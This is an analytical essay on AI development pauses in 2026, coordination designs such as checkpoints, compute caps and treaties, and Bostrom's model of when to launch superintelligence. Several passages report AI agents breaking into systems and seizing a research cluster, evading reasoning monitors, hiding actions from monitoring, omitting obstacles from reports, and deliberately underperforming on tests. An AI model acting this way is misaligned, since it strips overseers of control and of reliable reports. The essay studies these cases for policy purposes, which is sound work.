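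In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

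In late September, OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). About seven weeks later, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

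GPT-6.2 was not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the two performed similarly on most alignment tests, but that GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for helping AI improve itself. It may still have been better than GPT-6.1, since the published comparison is with GPT-6. But OpenAI evidently released it without waiting for such problems to be solved.

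Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale, filed in late October, warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that it also said rivals might not adopt similar safety measures. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but won't slow down alone. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. The shares began trading on 19 November, two days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2.

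### Why they paused

Several motives could explain the pauses, and they predict somewhat different behaviour.

If **conscience** was the main motive, the companies should have been careful even where no outsider would have noticed. There is some evidence that they were. OpenAI itself announced that Astra might have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to the July break-in. Askell and colleagues also warn against treating companies as if they cared only about profit, because that expectation can help make it true.

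However, conscience should also have made OpenAI hesitate in September. Rodriguez reports that testers told the company they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it detected around half the time that it was being tested, but OpenAI released it anyway. Conscience can even be a reason to race, because people who believe their company is more responsible than its rivals will see a rival's victory as a danger to the world. In the 2013 model, that belief counts as enmity, which makes the race more dangerous.

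**Liability** could explain the measures against break-ins fairly well. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any that lost money might sue, and cutting training runs off from the internet reduces that risk.

**Reputation** best explains why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions or misreports what it has done, and they would soon notice one that did. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand. OpenAI did release a model that was getting better at evading its monitors, but that would bother customers much less. The explanation isn't perfect, because a model that leaves obstacles out of its reports will also annoy customers. But by the time of that release, OpenAI had gone without its planned October release and was competing with a new model from Anthropic.

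**Fear of regulation** is harder to test as a motive. Companies sometimes police themselves to forestall government rules, and OpenAI publicised its August pause with a long statement and a briefing for reporters, but a company trying to win back customers would have done much the same. OpenAI's continued spending on monitoring suggests that it wanted more than publicity, since it could have impressed politicians more cheaply.

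OpenAI also had a simpler reason to stop. Its own agents had taken full control of one of its research clusters, and a company in that position needs to secure its computers regardless of ethics or legal liability. That need probably explains more of the July and August pauses than any other motive, while reputation probably mattered more in the decision about GPT-6.1. In both cases, much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI itself, as in the version of the game where disaster counts as −200 and care is the better choice.

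The pauses were also too short for OpenAI to lose its place among the leaders. The field has recently gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch index, so a developer that stopped completely for two weeks would fall about half a point behind. Neither company has yet given a rival a clear lead by pausing to reduce a danger that would fall mostly on other people.

Such a pause is becoming harder to afford. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Many of Anthropic's costs are fixed, while its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models. The company warns in its prospectus that slower-than-expected growth could strain its finances and make it more likely to default. Since November, its new shareholders have also had a financial stake in its continued growth.

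## What would coordinated action involve, and could it hold?

A company that would lose its place among the leaders by pausing alone would lose much less if its rivals paused too. In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help make such coordination possible. Pacing means limiting how fast the most capable AI improves, so that safety work can keep up. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories want an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement doesn't call for the slowdown itself.

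The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta, and they disagreed about what should come next. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the arrangements themselves before the government stepped in. Commentators also disagree about what the signatories want from a slowdown. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one who thinks nearly all of them want better chatbots and medicine without a singularity in 2027, and another who thinks many supporters expect a far stranger world and just want it to arrive slightly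 later.

The main designs differ in who would make the decisions and what they would have to measure.

| Design | Who decides | What they measure | How cheating could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checkpoints | A regulator or independent auditor | Dangerous abilities and evidence of control | Repeat tests, whistleblowers |
| Limits on computing power | Governments | Operations used in training | Chip sales, electricity use, inspections |
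| Evaluators inside companies | The company, or a regulator if the law requires them | Unreleased models and internal data | The evaluators' own access |
| Standards body | Its members, perhaps under government oversight | Performance on common tests | Audits, complaints from rivals |
| Multinational project | Member governments | Work at the shared site, and large data centres elsewhere | Staff from several countries, chip inspections |
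| Treaty banning superintelligence | Governments, above all the American and Chinese | Chips, training runs and research | Inspections, intelligence agencies |

### Safety checkpoints

Under a checkpoint system, a developer can go as fast as it likes until its model shows a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks. It must then show that it can control the model before building anything more capable. Rodriguez compares this to making a builder prove that a skyscraper is sound before adding more floors. The delay lasts until the developer can show that control, which might take no time or several years.

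Developers' own safety policies already contain rough checkpoints, called if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades, so companies should try out imperfect commitments and keep revising them, as they do with their products. This is sensible advice for a company learning what works. But a company that is free to revise its commitments can also escape them, so someone else needs to set the terms of a checkpoint meant to restrain rivals.

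That person would still need a test that works, and models increasingly recognise tests. Rodriguez reports that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests when the models worked out that a high score would stop their release. Another way to check a model is to read its written reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it.

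Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten models reaching a checkpoint is dangerous, and that the test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous models recognise the test and behave safely during it, the chance rises to nearly 6 per cent. If they all do, it is 10 per cent, the same as before the test.

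Checkpoints can also come too late. By the time a model fails one, it already exists, and somebody could steal it.

### OpenAI's proposed measure

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested basing checkpoints on a more general measure of ability. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. He didn't say what the first limit should be. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, because people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than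 give up that control, and that they asked other developers to make the same commitment.

The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, or token. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* = *N*.

For example, if a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means a better model. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other tests.

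Developers can measure perplexity early, before they have trained a model to act as an agent, but figures from different companies are hard to compare. Suppose two models each give a sentence a total probability of 1 in 2²⁰, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 20. Their perplexities are 4 and 2, although they predicted the sentence equally well. Measuring per character would solve that problem, provided everyone used the same texts and kept them out of training.

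Pachocki acknowledges that comparison is difficult and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its own progress on the measure, but the numbers come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. A binding limit would make this problem worse, because companies would then have a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", and InfoCom adds that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

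### Limits on computing power

Computing power is easier to count. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to determine which developers it covers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A speed limit would instead make that number a cap for everyone, and governments would raise it slowly or not at all.

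Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. If training gets three times as efficient each year, as estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. To keep capability from rising, governments would have to cut the ceiling on training compute by two-thirds every year, and each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rules.

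Even a fixed ceiling would slow growth, though. If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold, the effective size of those runs grows 13.5-fold. A fixed ceiling would leave only the threefold growth from efficiency. On the logarithmic scale researchers usually use to plot these trends, that is a slowdown of nearly 60 per cent. Companies could offset some of this slowdown by running finished models for longer on each task, unless the rules also covered the computing power used to run them.

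### Waiting periods and evaluators inside companies

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. ANI reported at the time that he committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation. Under that outline, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, evaluators would have access much like an employee's, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

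A waiting period has the most effect when AI is improving fastest. Suppose a developer can't start on the next model until the wait is over. With a 90-day wait, a company whose AI needs 120 days to build a successor would take 210 days per generation, or 75 per cent longer. A company whose AI needs only ten days would take 100, or ten times as long. In practice the delay would be shorter, since older models could continue the research during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by improving one model in many small steps and never announcing a new one.

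Anthropic has adopted a weaker version for itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company must wait 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier to work on future models, except for safety research. The company has also delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, until January, and says that no incident prompted the delay. At the field's recent pace, the Epoch index rises by a little over a point and a half in six weeks.

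Evaluators could check whether a company was keeping such a rule. METR, which Mowshowitz says is offering to help with pacing, has already tried something similar in a separate assessment of Anthropic. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended removing so much of the evidence from the published report, saying that it might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That argument doesn't apply to confidential reports to a regulator.

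Evaluators depend on a company's goodwill if they have no legal right to be there. They may also grow fond of the staff. Someone who has lunch with a research team every day for a year might hesitate to recommend shutting down its project.

### Standards bodies and a multinational project

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026. Common standards would settle some questions that developers now answer for themselves, such as what counts as "comparable" safeguards under OpenAI's clause about its rivals. But if the body's members write the tests and pay for the audits, they can weaken both. The standards might also arrive too slowly, because international technical standards typically take about three years to write and AI companies release new models every few months.

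A multinational project would go further by replacing the rivals with one developer, which would have no competitor to justify cutting corners. The Multinational AGI Consortium, proposed in 2023, would be the only organisation allowed to build the most advanced AI, and its member states would prevent anyone else from doing so. Scientists from several countries would work in the same building, which would make it hard for one government to use the project secretly.

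Governments would first have to agree on who contributes, who votes and who gets the benefits. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union refused. A country that leads in AI today might make a similar offer, and its rivals might also refuse.

### A treaty banning superintelligence

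Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, published a draft agreement in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

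The draft sets its limit at just 16 chips, in an industry that buys them by the hundred thousand, so that a group too small to notice would also be too slow to matter. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. More efficient training would undermine this within a few years, so the draft also restricts research on algorithms. That is probably its most demanding provision, because research is harder for inspectors to find than a data centre.

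If a country refused to stop, the coalition would start with sanctions and could ultimately destroy its data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, since nobody benefits from winning a race that ends in extinction. Their argument holds only if governments agree about the risk.

A national ban would be easier to pass but would bind only one country. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence in the United States. Amodei rejects even a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not reach superintelligence first and that developers can build AI safely.

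### How to catch a cheat

Verification means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement. It is easiest with physical things. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Inspectors could keep a register of the chips and count them. Satellites can spot large data centres, and electricity companies know who is using a lot of power. To check what a declared data centre is doing, inspectors could rerun a randomly chosen part of a training run and see whether they get the same result.

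No single verification method has to be very good if several are used together. Suppose each of three methods has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in a given year. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66 per cent in one year (1 − 0.7³) and 88 per cent in two. The chance falls to 41 per cent for a project that takes only six months, so verification gets weaker as training gets cheaper and quicker.

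American chip policy may also make inspection harder later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US tightened its restrictions again in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they are still allowed to buy, because they were trying to develop their own. He thinks they are probably many years behind. But if they succeed, China will have a supply of chips that no foreign register covers.

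### What governments agreed in 2026

None of these designs was in force by the beginning of December. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its measures concern how companies govern themselves and don't limit how fast they develop AI.

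The United States and China held their first AI dialogue that month (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry gave much the same account, Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports.

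The channel's usefulness will depend on what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two governments would then need to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

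Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI launch major military actions by itself. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. As Bessent described it, the agreement would technically allow an officer to approve every AI recommendation within two seconds.

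Trump also announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, and said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. SI, short for super intelligence, is his preferred name for AI. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### China, and the least careful developer

The public record from 2026 is weak evidence against the most common objection to coordinated action, which is that China won't comply. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was ahead.

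A common limit stops the leader from pulling further away, so the country in second place has more to gain from it. That gives China a reason to sign, but also a reason to call for limits it doesn't intend to keep. For both China and the United States, willingness to accept inspectors would be much better evidence of intent than speeches. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly all that current relations allow.

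A badly designed pause could also let the least careful developer catch up. Suppose the leading companies are nine months ahead of a reckless one that hasn't agreed to pause and doesn't slow down. A six-month pause would cut their lead to three months, and a twelve-month pause would leave them three months behind. Amodei puts the leading American companies' advantage over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, Freedom Bunker reports, while Trump claims at least a year. On either estimate, America could pause alone only briefly without losing its lead.

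Anyone outside the agreement would probably slow down somewhat, since they could no longer learn from the leaders' new models. But even if everyone complies, the end of a pause could bring a sudden jump in the size of training runs. Suppose companies stop large training runs for two years, while each year their supply of chips doubles and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The first run after the pause could then be effectively 36 times as large as the last one before it. Governments could avoid this jump by raising the limit on training runs in steps, or by restricting chip production as well. The agreement has to include a plan for ending the pause.

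### Whether the big companies would benefit

Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI start-up, calling Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office". Like Andreessen, Le Pogam complains that safety rules favour big companies over start-ups.

He is right about rules that mostly create paperwork, and big companies might also welcome the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing their own requirements that developers disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents. But a limit on capability holds back the companies at the frontier and gives smaller ones time to catch up. The incumbents also don't all seem eager for Amodei's plan, since Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

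Still, exempting small companies can't be a permanent solution. If five years from now a start-up can train a dangerous model, the government will have to either regulate start-ups or accept the danger.

### Capture and erosion

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. A tyrant would have strong reason to seek control of an agency that could close any data centre in the world.

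But leaving everything to competition is also dangerous. People can lose control of AI because a small group seizes it, or because competition erodes it through gradual disempowerment. Protecting against one often increases the risk of the other. Dividing control among many competitors prevents any one group from seizing all of it, but also leaves nobody able to stop the erosion. A single authority could stop the erosion, but a coup could then give one group complete control.

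A ban carries less of this risk than a shared laboratory, because a regulator that can only forbid things is less dangerous in the wrong hands than a multinational project that owns the world's most capable AI. But inspectors and intelligence agencies would still need wide powers to enforce a ban.

Dividing the authority also helps. Suppose five governments share it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of coming under the control of someone who would abuse it. If any one of them could act alone, the chance of at least one abuser would be 41 per cent. If three have to agree, the chance that three or more are abusers is below 1 per cent. These figures assume that the governments' risks are independent, which they may not be if one superpower can bully the rest. Giving such a body powers that don't expire would be a mistake, because a bad arrangement could then become as hard to reverse as the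 ones it was meant to prevent.

### Asilomar and nuclear arms control

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health based guidelines on this agreement in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years, as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

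The Asilomar pause held without inspectors or a treaty. Only a limited number of laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public grants, and there was hardly any biotechnology industry that stood to lose money. AI developers are also few, but they have shareholders and hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop when they are worried, but it provides little evidence about whether they could do so under that kind of pressure.

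Nuclear arms control is a better guide to agreements between enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in 1972, and each used satellites to check on the other. Under a 1987 treaty, they destroyed 2,692 shorter-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. By contrast, the 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it.

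These successes came slowly, and not all of them lasted. The first limits on missiles came 27 years after Hiroshima, and the 1987 treaty collapsed in 2019 after the Americans accused Russia of breaking it. AI is also harder to limit than missiles. The same chips can train a better model every year, so a fixed cap on chips, unlike one on missiles, would become less restrictive over time.

The historian Michael Bess contrasts two routes to shared governance. Countries can plan, recognising a danger and deliberately building institutions to deal with it, or they can muddle through, improvising after each crisis as common rules accumulate. Nuclear arms control developed mostly by muddling through. For example, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how badly they needed one.

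AI governance is also developing piecemeal, with an incident channel set up after a summer of break-ins. This approach requires crises that are bad enough to alarm governments but mild enough to survive, with time to act between them, which a fast transition might not provide. Governments can't plan a treaty that neither president wants, but they can prepare the parts that any later agreement would need. Counting chips, requiring companies to report incidents and giving evaluators a legal right to inform a regulator would be useful whether that agreement limited the pace of AI development or imposed a ban.

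## How long would it be worth waiting for safer AI?

Anthropic is delaying its next leading model by six weeks, while Yudkowsky and Soares would put off superintelligence indefinitely. Choosing between such delays requires comparing the harms and benefits of waiting, which Bostrom tries to do in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

Bostrom first estimates how many deaths a delay could cause. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, so delaying superintelligence by a year could cause up to 62 million deaths, and delaying it by six weeks up to about 7 million. The toll would be that high only if superintelligence ended nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, which here means that he counts only the interests of people alive today.

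### The simplest calculation

Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. The average person alive now can expect to live about 40 more years. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent of whom die each year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

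If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The limit depends heavily on what medicine can achieve. If ageing proves too hard to cure and success brings only 60 years of life, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, the limit rises to 67 per cent.

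In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to read the 97 per cent as an acceptable risk. It is only the level of risk above which launching would no longer raise life expectancy. The calculation also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower.

### What a year of waiting buys

Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year until launch, which matches an average remaining life of 40 years. Suppose the launch risk is 20 per cent, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. After a year the risk is 18 per cent, which raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80 to 82 per cent, a proportional gain of 2.5 per cent. But each person had a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year. The gain and loss are almost equal, and the exact formula gives a best wait of eight months.

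The table shows the best wait in some of his other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

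The longest waits are worthwhile when the risk is very high and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily. If safety progress is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary. If it is very slow, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify a long delay.

If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

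(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

The starting risk affects how long to wait but not how much risk to accept when the wait ends. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula puts that acceptable risk at 18.6 per cent, which most people would consider an extraordinary gamble.

The constant death rate makes waiting look worse than it is. Most people die old, and 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population per year. With that figure in place of 2.5 per cent, the formula gives a risk at launch of between 6 and 7 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is then around ten years instead of eight months, even allowing for today's population ageing in the meantime. Correcting this one simplification weakens Bostrom's claim that the best delays tend to be short.

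People's interests in the timing conflict because their chances of dying soon differ. If launching now carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, launching immediately is better for someone with much more than a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in the coming year. In rich countries, that mostly means the seriously ill and people in their seventies or older. Nearly everyone younger would do better to wait. Bostrom accepts that this conflict exists, but argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

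One could object that the old have already had a full life, so the young should come first. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

### How much people value distant years

A life of 1,400 years is worth less to someone who cares more about the near future. If people discount each future year by 3 per cent, those 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years they can expect now are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97 to 44 per cent. If life after success is twice as good as life now, it rises to 72 per cent.

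People also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom allows for this by valuing a life of *L* years (discounted and adjusted for quality) at *L* to the power of 0.74, an exponent based on studies in health economics. Doubling *L* then makes a life only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is worth 0.84 times as much as the life one already has. With this adjustment, the limit is about 61 per cent.

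These changes affect the best wait much less when safety improves at a reasonable pace than when it improves very slowly. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years in the basic version and 11.3 with discounting. If life after success is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and adding risk aversion as well raises it to 8.4. With a starting risk of 80 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, discounting alone lengthens the wait from 14 years to 76.

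### Before and after AGI exists

Safety research may speed up once AGI exists. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how much of what they learn will apply to AGI. Afterwards, they can test AGI itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at first, then slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 3.6 months after AGI exists, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. A starting risk of 20 per cent would fall to about 14 per cent after 3.6 months and 10.5 per cent after another year, but only to about 8 per cent after five more years. The best time to launch is after 1.3 years, when the fast progress ends.

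This is the main reason Bostrom favours moving quickly and then pausing briefly, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally take another ten years to build, and the risk of launching it now is either 20 or 50 per cent. If the risk falls by 5 per cent a year before AGI exists and then follows the schedule above, the best plan in both cases is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, if that is possible.

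The conclusion depends on the assumed burst, and Bostrom chose those rates for illustration. He also assumes that all the danger comes at launch. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so a system can do harm while researchers are still trying to make it safe. Somebody could also steal it. The case for hurrying to build AGI weakens as the danger from an unreleased system increases.

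Conditions outside the laboratory could also change the best length for a pause. If almost-AGI systems spread biological weapons and the death rate doubled, the 1.3-year pause in the 20 per cent case would shrink to less than seven months. Effective anti-ageing drugs would lengthen it. If people knew that such drugs would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years. That wait would add about as much risk of dying as a wait of less than ten years does now.

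While they wait, researchers may also learn how dangerous a system is. Bostrom imagines a series of tests in which a system with an 80 per cent risk fails each test 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 5 or an 80 per cent risk. If it passes one test, the chance that it has the lower risk rises to 83 per cent, and a second pass raises it to 96 per cent. Such tests can identify a terrible system but do little to distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

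The best policy is then to launch soon if a system keeps passing safety tests and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, this policy lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the pause by two years. But the systems in Bostrom's scenarios never try to pass the tests, whereas real models sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it.

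### Pauses that go wrong

A pause that looks worthwhile in theory can still be bad policy. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some are practical, such as cheating and the jump in training runs after a pause ends, and others are political. If a pause comes too early and seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. If campaigners predict a disaster that doesn't happen, people may not believe their next warning. An exemption for national security could move the research into military laboratories, with more emphasis on weapons and less outside scrutiny.

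A pause meant to be short might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people deciding when to launch might always be young and healthy enough that waiting suited them personally. By the time they wanted to launch, younger people with the same reason to wait could have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single world authority could keep postponing for a very long time.

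He is most comfortable with a leading developer pausing while it is ahead, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. Among nearly equal companies, it might last only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks they might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors. A government ban could last longer but would carry more of the political risks. Rules that allowed a launch once a system met safety standards would be better in theory, but he doubts officials could write them precisely enough.

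His list is a good argument for a short pause at a late stage, but it would need early preparation. Someone would have to recognise when AGI first existed and stop several competitors at once. Governments that had spent the previous years trying to build AGI as quickly as possible would be badly placed to do that.

### Saving people and saving humanity

A simpler model that Binder published in 2021 shows how much depends on whose survival one counts. It maximises the chance of getting through both the wait and the launch. One more year of waiting helps if it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the background risk takes away. The best moment to launch is therefore when

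yearly fall in launch risk / chance of success = yearly background risk.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year. When the risk has reached *p*, it is falling by 0.2*p* a year and the chance of success is 1 − *p*. For a person with a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of dying, the condition is

0.2*p* / (1 − *p*) = 0.025,

which gives *p* = 1/9, or about 11 per cent. The risk takes about 3 years to fall that far.

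For humanity as a whole, ordinary deaths don't count as background risk, because other people are born. Suppose all other threats to human survival add up to 0.1 per cent a year. The right-hand side is then 0.001, and *p* is 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent. The risk takes about 18 years to fall to that level.

| When to launch | A living person's chance of coming through | Humanity's chance |
|---|---|---|
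| Now | 80% | 80% |
| In 3 years | 83% | 89% |
| In 18 years | 63% | 98% |

In both columns, a three-year wait is better than launching today. Waiting another 15 years would raise humanity's chance by 9 percentage points but lower a living person's by 20. A government threatened by a rival might face a higher risk to its own survival than humanity does. If it estimated that risk at 1 per cent a year, it would launch once the danger to everyone had fallen to about 5 per cent.

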